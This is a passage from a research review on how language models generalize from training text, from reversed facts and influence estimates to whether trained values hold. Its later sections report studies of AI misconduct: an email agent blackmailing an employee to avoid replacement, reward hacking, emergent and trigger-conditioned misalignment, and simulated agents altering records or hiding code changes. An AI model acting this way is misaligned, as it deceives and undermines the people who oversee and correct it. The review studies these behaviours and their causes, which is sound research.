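4. Correct for curvature, so that changes count for less if they would quickly damage the model's predictions on the rest of its training data.
5. Multiply the two sets of numbers and add up the products.

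As a formula:

influence = − (slopes of the completion's log-probability)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (slopes of the text's loss)

The matrix H describes the curvature. It is far too large to invert exactly, so the researchers approximated it and considered only the weights in the feed-forward blocks. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, so the answers seem to come from many texts rather than one or two.

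The six-token table that illustrated next-token training can also illustrate this calculation. Training on "Barrington director" gives a slope of −5/6 for "director" and 1/6 for each of the other five tokens, all in the row for "Barrington". A query with "director" after "Barrington" has the same slopes in the same row, so the influence without the curvature correction is 25/36 + 5/36, or about 0.83. When the query has "Barrington" after "director", the influence is zero because its slopes are in a different row and every product is zero.

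### Shared themes in a fixed order

Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for those with the most influence on each query. These are some of the passages they show:

| Query | Influential text for the 810-million model | Influential text for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant refuses to be shut down | News about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing" | A novel's scene in which the crew tell the ship's computer, Hal, that they must leave |
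| A word problem about selling clips | A court case about clips that secured an elevator | A worked explanation of average numbers of friends |
| A joke answer that makes Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada | An item about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | A satire on Brexit |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | An economics text that names the index | Another economics text that names the index |

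In the first three rows, the small model's passages share little more than words with the query, while the large model's passages share a theme, a method or a tone with it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains that if a model spliced its answers together from training passages, the influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Passages that share only a theme with the answer suggest that the model has learned higher-level concepts.

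But for simple factual queries (the last row), the influential passages often contained the necessary information at every model size. Abstraction therefore grew with model size mostly in style, themes and procedures, and much less in plain facts.

The researchers also selected some of the examples in the table. For the clips problem, they showed the large model's second most influential passage, and for the small model they skipped five passages that only repeated words. They set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether these were errors.

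They measured influence across languages more systematically. For two queries, they took the ten most influential English passages for each model and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size.

To test word order, the researchers invented a fact and wrote their own training texts. The prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion was "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a text hardly affected its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the office. Changing the meaning reduced the influence.

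Putting the name first also reduced the influence, but not to zero. The influence stayed the same when the researchers deleted the mention of the presidency from the name-first text, so what remained came only from the words "Zorald Pfaff", not from the statement that Pfaff was president. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called Gleem, gave the same result.

Order mattered for translation too. The query was an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, and the researchers estimated the influence of one set of translated sentences on the 52-billion-parameter model:

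| Training text | Influence |
|---|---|
| Each English sentence followed by its Mandarin translation | 0.116 |
| Each Mandarin sentence followed by its English translation | 0.030 |
| Mandarin sentences alone | about 0.020 |

Adding the English before the Mandarin raised the influence by about 0.096, while adding it after the Mandarin raised it by only about 0.010. The trend was similar in the other model sizes. The largest model could draw on a passage that shared only a theme with the query, yet gained almost nothing from an exact translation in the wrong order. This fits the researchers' suggestion that a network uses different layers to represent words it has read and words it is about to predict.

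### How reliable are the estimates?

As Grosse and colleagues warn, estimates based on small changes to a finished model could miss larger reorganizations during training, such as grokking.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic doubt in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They finetuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on harmless instructions mixed with a few answers to harmful requests. Llama complied with less than 1% of new harmful requests after training on harmless instructions alone, but with about 90% after training on a mixture, so the harmful examples had evidently caused the change.

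The researchers then used three versions of influence functions to find the training examples responsible for Llama's harmful answers. When half of the training data was harmful, the methods found a harmful example at least 92% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they found one 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, worse than picking at random. A simpler method, searching for training examples with similar internal representations, succeeded 97.7% of the time.

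Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The curvature estimates contain errors, finetuning may stop before the weights have settled, and a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour. They suspect that earlier successes depended on the particular cases chosen.

Their criticism does not apply directly to Grosse and colleagues, who studied pretrained models and used a different approximation. But that approximation was about as accurate as one of the methods that failed, so the difference does little to answer the criticism. Comparing internal representations would not settle the question about meaning either, because it assumes that texts a model represents similarly also affect each other in training. That assumption is in doubt for a sentence and its reverse.

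The criticism weakens the finding about themes more than the finding about order, because the trend towards shared themes rests mainly on influence estimates. Berglund and colleagues, like Allen-Zhu and Li, found the effect of order without such estimates, by training models and testing them.

### Facts that no training text states

Other training experiments provide direct evidence that models can learn more than their texts state. In one experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". Together, the distances implied that the city was Paris, but no document stated this. The model could then identify the city and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there. It did this without seeing the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

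In another experiment, a model trained on individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. A model trained only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function, such as 3x + 2, could write a definition of the function and compute its inverse.

GPT-3.5 did substantially better when it was trained on examples than when it was given the same kind of examples in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite for reversed celebrity facts, where the prompt worked far better. A plausible reason is that many small weight updates accumulate weak evidence well, whereas reversing a fact requires the model to reuse one particular sentence.

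GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. They had chosen and adjusted the tasks using GPT-3.5, which if anything should have favoured the older model. They left the function task out of this comparison because finetuning GPT-4 was expensive. The two models also differ in more than size. Performance was unreliable, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures. Models learned to predict new distances or outputs much more consistently than they learned to state the hidden fact.

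In one result that resembles a reversal, the models could select the right codename when given the value it stood for. But if the question lists several codenames, a model can answer without a reversal by recalling each codename's value and comparing it with the one given, just as models in multiple-choice tests could check each celebrity's name against a description.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained a single layer with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They then examined what the addition contributed to the network's activity as it processed two texts, one from the training data and one about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contribution pointed along nearly the same line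 for almost every token they checked.

This suggested that one fixed vector might be enough. A vector the researchers trained from scratch worked at least as well as LoRA for unknown cities, unknown functions and a task in which the model learned to prefer either risky or safe options. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the codename appeared. In the safe version of the options task, the vector they extracted from LoRA pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

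Wang and colleagues propose that the pretrained model already represents the concept and uses it for many tasks, so training only has to find a vector that activates it. This does not yet explain why neither LoRA nor a single vector enabled the model to report that a hidden trigger controlled its behaviour, or why repeated training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function.

If the proposal is right, it helps explain why a model can identify City 50337 but cannot name the director of "A Journey Through Time". Gemma or GPT-3.5 already stores Paris's location, country and food, so training only has to connect the codename to those facts. Daphne Barrington and her film are both new, so training has to create the link from the film to her.

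### Facts in a second language

Translation can test whether a model has learned a sentence's meaning while keeping the names in the same order. "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and its Spanish equivalent both put the person before the city, so a model that has learned the content of one should be able to complete the other.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained models with about 2 million parameters on two artificial languages, each a set of sentence patterns, whose only shared words were names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language in which they had appeared, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

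The result depended on whether a model came to represent the same fact similarly in both languages early in training. A measure of this similarity had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy across languages. Two properties of the data encouraged the model to keep the languages apart:

- **The language helped to predict the answer.** Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, for example, so a model can lower its loss by learning which cities go with which language. When the researchers balanced the answers across languages, transfer improved even if no fact appeared in both.
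- **The language was easy to recognize.** When the models read single characters instead of whole words, they could not identify the language as quickly, and more facts carried over.

In one set of experiments, using more sentence patterns helped substantially, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not. So more training alone does not guarantee shared representations, though these models were small and a much larger network might behave differently.

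Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real languages. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 55 billion tokens of Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts so that the model could learn these facts only from English. Each test had one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones.

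| Training in Persian | Persian accuracy on facts the model knew in English | Persian accuracy on facts it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Sentences about the subjects removed | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| All sentences kept | 59.7% | 32.1% |

The second row shows some transfer, because Persian training improved accuracy only on the facts the model knew in English, but most of those facts did not carry over. Removing a similar number of unrelated sentences hardly changed the results, so the smaller amount of Persian text was not the cause.

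However, the test was severe, because Persian has its own script and the model had never seen these subjects' names written in it. The model may have failed to recognize Albert Einstein's name in Persian, rather than failed to apply what it knew about him. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further, but those sentences would not have told the model who the people were.

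Transfer depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in the English text. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, transfer was close to its level without Persian training. For subjects that appeared 100,000 to 10 million times, the model answered 46% to 51% of the questions correctly in Persian. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. How often a fact appeared was the main influence on recall in every language, though some rare facts, especially those involving names, carried over from English.

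The effect of model size is less clear. Goldman and colleagues (2025), cited by Oji and colleagues, found that larger models recalled more facts but were not much better at transferring them between languages. That study compared existing models without controlling their training data. Its result is compatible with the growing influence of English passages that Grosse and colleagues measured, because an English passage may make a Korean answer more probable without making it the most probable one. Grosse and colleagues also tested only two queries.

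### Texts that deny a claim

A text can also mention a claim in order to reject it. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that models can fail to learn negations from their training text.

The training objective may be one reason. Suppose a correction reads "Daphne Barrington did not direct 'A Journey Through Time'". Lowering the loss on the title means making it more probable after the preceding words, which include Barrington's name. Ideally, this change would apply only when "not" is present. But if training also strengthens a general association between Barrington and the film, the correction could make the false claim more probable.

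*How Language Models Process Negation* finds that open models also often answer negated questions incorrectly, even though some of their internal components process the negation properly. Attention in the later layers favours simple shortcuts, and disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy. A model can therefore represent a sentence's meaning correctly and still answer incorrectly. These results concern negation in prompts and don't show that the same shortcuts interfere with learning from negated text.

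Models can learn to discount some of their training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more information from sources whose claims agreed with other training data than from sources whose claims were contradicted by it. Those models had other examples showing which claims to trust, whereas the effect of a lone correction depends on how the model treats a single word.

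### Valid inferences and invented ones

If a model learns from a text's meaning, it should draw the conclusions that follow from it and avoid those that don't. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the same associative process produces both kinds of conclusion.

They finetuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. For a fifth of the people, the data contained two facts, such as that someone lives in Paris and speaks French. For the others, it contained only the first, and they tested whether the model would infer the second. In other versions of the data, the second fact had no real connection to the first. For example, people who lived in a certain country might all program in Java.

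The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by probability and recorded the position of the one that fitted the pattern, counting from zero. Random ranking would give an average position of 4.5. A model that could only distinguish the five candidates of the right kind, such as programming languages, from the other five would average 2.

| Pairing in the training data | Average rank, best model to worst |
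|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 to 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 to 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| Sport and type of music | 0.17 to 1.28 |

The models did best when the pairing matched the real world, probably because they had already learned it in pretraining. But several models also learned arbitrary pairings well, and a few people with both facts were enough. The results near 2 are much weaker evidence, since they may show little more than that the model had learned to answer with a colour.

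Huang and colleagues trace this behaviour to the same preference for small solutions that makes the Identity Bridge work. A simplified case has two people who live in Paris, and the data gives a language for only one of them:

| Person | Score for Paris | Score for French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | r |

Training determines every score except r. The nuclear norm of this table is

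√(3 + r² + 2|r − 1|)

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if r is 0 and reaches its minimum of exactly 2 if r is 1. A model biased toward a small nuclear norm will therefore infer that Raul speaks French. If the second column stood for Java, the model would infer that Raul programs in Java by the same calculation, because the norm does not depend on whether one fact is a reason to expect the other.

The researchers proved that gradient descent has this preference in a one-layer transformer that keeps two of its weight matrices separate. When they merged the two matrices, as many theoretical studies do for convenience, the model no longer made the inference. Proofs about simplified networks can therefore miss a form of generalization that occurs in slightly more realistic ones.

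"Hallucination" is a somewhat harsh name for the Java inference. If the data gives a programming language for some residents of a country, and it is always Java, then Java is a reasonable guess for the next resident. The person is fictitious, so no fact contradicts the guess. The experiment mainly shows that a correct inference from a new fact is weak evidence that the model understood why it follows. A better test would include pairings that are common in the data but described there as coincidences.

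### Which abilities grow with size?

Size appears to help most with recognizing what different texts or examples have in common, such as themes and procedures in the influence estimates, perhaps hidden facts in the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and patterns within a prompt. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested whether models could infer a hidden rule during a session. Among open models, the share of sessions in which they succeeded rose roughly as a power of the number of parameters, though people still inferred the rule more often than the models.

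There is no comparable trend for reversing new facts. Every size of GPT-3 that Berglund and colleagues tested failed to reverse them, and the effect of order on translation persisted across the models that Grosse and colleagues studied. The evidence on size is mixed for transfer between languages. Huang and colleagues tested only models of similar size, so their results do not show whether larger models are better at telling a valid inference from a coincidence.

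This difference may arise because a larger model has more concepts, and more general ones, that it can connect to a new text. That would help it recognize Paris from a list of distances, or recognize a plea for survival in an unfamiliar story. It would not by itself create a link from "A Journey Through Time" to Daphne Barrington, because none of the concepts the model already has contains that link.

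This explanation fits the experiments but remains a conjecture. The comparisons that favour larger models mostly involve familiar concepts, while the failures on reversal involve invented people, so the experiments differ in familiarity as well as in the kind of inference. To separate these factors, researchers could finetune models of several sizes on distances to an invented city whose description appears only in other finetuning documents. If larger models were also better at identifying that city, their advantage could not come only from concepts learned in pretraining.

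## Do the limits on facts also apply to trained values?

Trained values show some of the same limits as trained facts, though none is as absolute as the reversal curse. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it on descriptions of good conduct, and the change often extends to situations the descriptions don't cover. But in several experiments the effect weakened as situations became less like the training data, and a small amount of contrary training could undo it.

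A value here means a tendency to prefer some kinds of action over others in many situations. Honesty, for example, is a tendency to tell the truth even when a lie would be convenient. Developers can teach a value through demonstrations, which show an assistant choosing well, or through descriptions, which state how the assistant behaves and why. Training on descriptions is closer to the Barrington experiments, because the model later has to act on a statement that is no longer in its context.

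### The first tests of description

In a 2023 study, Berglund and colleagues measured how often a model would act on a description alone. They described seven invented chatbots, each with its own task, such as replying in German or giving a country's telephone code, but included no examples of the chatbots' replies. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 different wordings of each description raised the score to 17%.

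Those prompts named the chatbot. When other prompts mentioned only its maker or another alias, the model had to combine two documents, and the best score was 9%.

Larger models acted on the descriptions more often in both families that the researchers tested. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, so the gain came mostly from being better at using them. Part of the gain also came from greater skill at the tasks, since smaller models did worse even with the description in the prompt.

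Nothing in that experiment contradicted the descriptions, but in *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested descriptions that conflicted with the pattern in the demonstrations. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on examples in which the assistant answered questions about broken objects but refused questions about injured body parts. The training data also included statements, in many wordings, that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that did not appear in the examples.

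These statements shifted the log-odds of answering by 0.58 in the intended direction. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1% chance of answering would become a little under 2% (the paper gives 3%). The effect was statistically significant, but the model still nearly always followed the examples.

To study the effect of model size, Meinke and Evans had models write short profiles of teachers. In the examples, most teachers from European countries were men and most from African countries were women, or the other way round. Statements then gave the opposite proportion for a few countries that the examples left out. These statements shifted the answers by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 in the largest, which has several hundred times as many parameters. But they shifted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more than the 13-billion one. Simple word matching cannot explain the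 effect, because most of it remained significant when the statements used "men" and "women" and the answers required "Male" and "Female".

The two studies therefore differ on the effect of model size, possibly because they measured different things. Larger models are better at carrying out a description when they have nothing else to go on. When a model also has contrary examples, its behavior depends on how strongly the description influences it relative to the examples, and size may not change that balance much.

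Meinke and Evans were interested in a danger called the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. They imagined a model whose pretraining text predicts that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028, and whose finetuning shows only harmless replies from earlier years. In 2028, the model could follow either the examples or the prediction. Because the effects were small and showed no clear trend with model size, they saw no cause for concern at the time.

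### Documents about an assistant's character

Later experiments used far more text. Many used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and finetuning in which developers continue next-token training on documents they choose. To train values, they might use essays, news reports or stories about an AI that behaves well.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of text about AI behavior in the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

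In a common test of such training, the model plays a company's email agent. It discovers that the company plans to replace it and that it could prevent this by blackmailing an employee or leaking data. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none written with blackmail in mind. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which is some evidence that they had not merely memorized it. However, these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately.

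The researchers also trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. This lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding the assistant's ethical reasons to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well on the tests and better on a broader audit. In this case, what the model learned about advising others carried over to its own actions.

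Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can also determine which value a model learns from the same examples. They finetuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After finetuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

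They then tried the method on the email agent, using documents about why an AI should not put its own survival first:

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The example conversations were short exchanges without tools or long email threads, so the good conduct carried over to a very different kind of task. But the documents directly discussed fear of termination, the motive that the test is designed to provoke. The result shows that a model can apply a trained principle in a new setting, but it is weaker evidence about motives that none of the documents discussed.

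OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less success. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose well, a second on the same number in which AIs chose badly, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good choices did best and the copy trained on bad choices did worst. On most tests with more realistic conversations, those two copies behaved about equally well. On tests of autonomous work, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. Training on bad choices sometimes even led to better behaviour.

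OpenAI used fictional scenarios from the dataset of Tice and colleagues. The more successful experiments at Anthropic used documents that explained a particular character's principles, and followed them with examples of that character. Either difference could explain OpenAI's weaker result, but the result still suggests that training on documents that show an AI's choices has a limited effect by itself.

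### How easily later training overrides a description

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when finetuning is not perfectly consistent with the documents used in midtraining. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter of rules about which crew deserves the work or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained models on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then finetuned them on 8,192 assignments.

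In the first version, both motives led to the same choice in every assignment. In the second, 164 assignments, or 2%, showed a choice that only the opposite motive would explain. The tests then used cases in which the motives conflicted. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters:

| Finetuning data | Charter-trained model follows the charter | Profit-trained model picks the cheapest crew |
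|---|---|---|
| Every assignment fits both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 164 assignments fit only the opposite motive | 13% | 46% |

The charter-trained model behaved almost the same in conversation. It could still recite the rules, and its answers expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. A developer who relied on interviews would have missed that its choices had reversed.

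The documents' effect was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 8,028 assignments provided no evidence about which motive the trainers wanted, and the 164 informative ones all favored the same motive, so a learner could reasonably treat those as the best guide to its job. Still, real training data is likely to contain occasional examples that reward the wrong motive, and in this experiment very few were enough to outweigh the documents.

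In another test, which resembles the experiments on isolated facts, finetuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. It followed the other two 53% of the time after midtraining on documents about them, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the documents described these two clauses without showing AIs applying them. In a second invented setting, a dialect of the Python programming language, models followed undemonstrated rules less often as finetuning went on.

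Baines and colleagues trained most models only once per condition, and both settings are simple. They also concede that leading companies may have better methods.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model endorses and how it learns. They studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned in unrelated ways. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that cheating no longer implies bad intentions.

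Jose and Stastny tried to give Llama 3.3 70B the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and then rewarded it for passing coding tests that contained errors. Before the second stage, the model's responses supported the documents' view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Putting the same message in the training prompt prevented most of the harm.

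Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini could reverse a fact in its prompt but not the same fact in its weights. But when Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking to ethical stances it had no earlier connection to, models that learned to cheat did adopt those stances. The researchers conclude that documents can add new associations but do not easily override existing ones, such as the association between cheating and bad character. They also suspect that their documents strengthened that association by discussing the two together.

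### Narrow training that spreads

Sometimes the effects of training spread too far. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a rank-1 LoRA, the simplest kind of low-rank addition to a model's weights, can be enough. The paper also notes that, unlike jailbroken models, these models may still refuse openly harmful requests.

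Emergent misalignment spreads unevenly across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before finetuning helped to predict which questions it would later misbehave on. They also found that finetuning shifted this activity in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Both findings fit the idea that narrow training strengthens something the model already represents, much as a single vector was enough to make Gemma treat a codename as a known city.

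Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of its training. The model outperformed one trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Rewarding good conduct only in conversations about health also improved behaviour on other subjects. The trained model was also harder to corrupt, as later finetuning on bad medical advice did far less damage to its behaviour outside medicine.

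This appears to be the opposite of the reversal curse. The two probably differ because honesty and malice are familiar concepts that a model can strengthen as a whole, unlike the link from a new film to its director.

But broad behaviour can also depend on narrow cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The misalignment had spread beyond cooking, but only where the prompt mentioned fish or the sea.

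The effect was larger with insecure code. Mixing it with ordinary helpful conversations kept GPT-4o's misaligned answers below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt specified that the answer be formatted as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on 90%.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong in either case.

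Some cues triggered the trained behavior regardless of their meaning. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler. With the original prompt, they almost always did, and they still did at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character. This resembles the result in *Negation Neglect*, except that here the negation was in the prompt. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different training prompt produced far fewer accidental triggers.

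### An argument from facts to values

These experiments bear on an argument that good conduct in training may not extend to the situations where it matters most:

1. Training on a statement changes only what a model does in response to cues like those in the training text.
2. A value taught in the same way depends on the cues that accompanied it.
3. A situation that training never included, such as a real chance to act against the developers and succeed, offers different cues.
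4. Training has therefore not secured good conduct in that situation.

The first step is true of reversal but too strong as a general claim. Models answer reworded questions, and the copies of Llama trained on data about cheese applied their values to art and politics. More accurately, training affects whatever the model already connects with the training text, through earlier practice or learned concepts. This weaker claim still supports the argument, because developers usually can't list those connections in advance, and few would guess, for example, that asking for a Python string could elicit a malicious answer.

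The conditional misalignment experiments are direct evidence for the second step, though they concern bad conduct. There is some evidence for good conduct too. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research and found more misconduct when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think.

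Berglund and colleagues describe a human counterpart to this gap. If Brad Pitt woke with amnesia and read that Brad Pitt needed daily medicine, he would not look for the medicine until he realized he was Brad Pitt. A model can likewise learn what Claude would do without applying it to itself. The problem resembles a two-hop question, in which the model must identify itself as Claude and then recall how Claude behaves.

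However, developers usually teach values with more varied training than researchers used for the Barrington fact. They combine documents, conversations and rewards across many subjects, and each source adds cues. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of these methods added up, and that giving the model tools it did not need made safety training more effective. The second step is therefore a matter of degree, because a value should depend less on any one cue as training becomes more varied.

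Developers can simulate a chance to defect, so the third step depends on whether the model can tell the simulation from a real opportunity. If it can't, the cues are the same and the step fails. If it can, its behavior in the simulation is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real case. Real opportunities are also hard to add to the training data, because a model that took one might already have done the harm.

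The LessWrong essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares two kinds of gap in training data. If a network learns to recognize forks from examples with three and five tines, a fork with four tines falls in a lake, a gap surrounded by training data. A fork with six tines falls in a bay, which has data on most sides but is open on one. A real chance for a model to defect is probably more like the bay. The emails, tools and requests may all be familiar, but training included no plan to defect that would have succeeded.

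After reporting progress on its original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Even in simulation, good results on one set of tests did not show that agents would behave well in another.

If the weaker versions of the steps hold, it follows that training has not secured good conduct, but not that the model will behave badly. The same limits should also weaken the influence of harmful ideas, since a model that has read about AI coups may fail to act on what it read. The small effects that Meinke and Evans found are some evidence of this. The model's behavior then depends on its other training. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on expectations from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

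### Do values need a reverse direction?

One reply is that the reversal curse doesn't matter for values, because a model acting on its values starts with a situation, such as a question or an opportunity, and chooses an action. It never has to start with the action and work out which situation calls for it. The chatbot study supports this reply, since models could sometimes go from a chatbot's name to its task.

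The reply is largely right about demonstrations, where the situation always comes before the response, but descriptions can use either order. A document might state that Claude refuses to deceive its developers even when the truth would lead to its replacement, which puts the conduct before the situation. When Berglund and colleagues trained Llama on instructions in that order, it almost never followed them. Varied documents can avoid this problem because they will usually state a principle in both orders, but a rule that appears in only a few sentences could still be affected.

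Applying a trained value in the forward direction also takes more than one step. To apply a rule against deception, a model first has to recognize that leaving a figure out of a report would be deceptive. If no training text connects omissions with deception, the model may have learned the rule and still not apply it here. This problem is closer to the failure to combine separate facts than to the reversal curse. Models have become much better at combining familiar facts, and deception is a familiar concept, so the problem should be smaller for common values than for the clauses of an invented charter.

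### Does wide spread show that the right value was learned?

Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret their results as early proof that training can reinforce broad and lasting good traits. If training on health conversations alone can make a model more honest in other areas, developers may not need to cover every situation. Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, describes how harmful traits can spread in the same way. In an interview summarized by Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans says stronger models are more vulnerable to this than weaker ones.

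These findings refute any claim that models learn values only case by case, but they don't show which feature of the training generalized. A model rewarded for honest answers might come to value honesty, or it might learn to produce whatever a careful grader would approve. Either would improve its scores on dozens of benchmarks, because graders approve of honesty on nearly all of them. The two would lead to different answers where no grader could detect a lie. The LessWrong essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that trainers may not recognize aligned behaviour even in training. They might mark down a truly aligned AI for telling them things they did not want to hear.

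The trading experiment shows the same ambiguity. The charter-trained model and the profit-trained one would both have scored full marks on a test that used only assignments fitting both motives. They differed only when the motives conflicted, and in that experiment the researchers could construct such cases.

Training on good examples can even cause harmful behaviour in other contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) finetuned Qwen and Llama models on behaviour that was appropriate in one context, then tested them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. The share of misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% in the gender equality tests, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% in the privacy tests. The models had generalized the behaviour widely without learning the conditions that made it right.

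Documents that explain the reasons for a behaviour are a partial solution, because a model can learn from them which feature matters. The cheese experiment shows that this can work when the examples fit both explanations equally well, but the trading experiment shows that very little contrary evidence may be enough to prevent it. Nobody has yet established how much explanation and how many consistent examples are needed for a motive to persist despite the contrary evidence in ordinary training.

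### Can written reasoning reconnect what training left apart?

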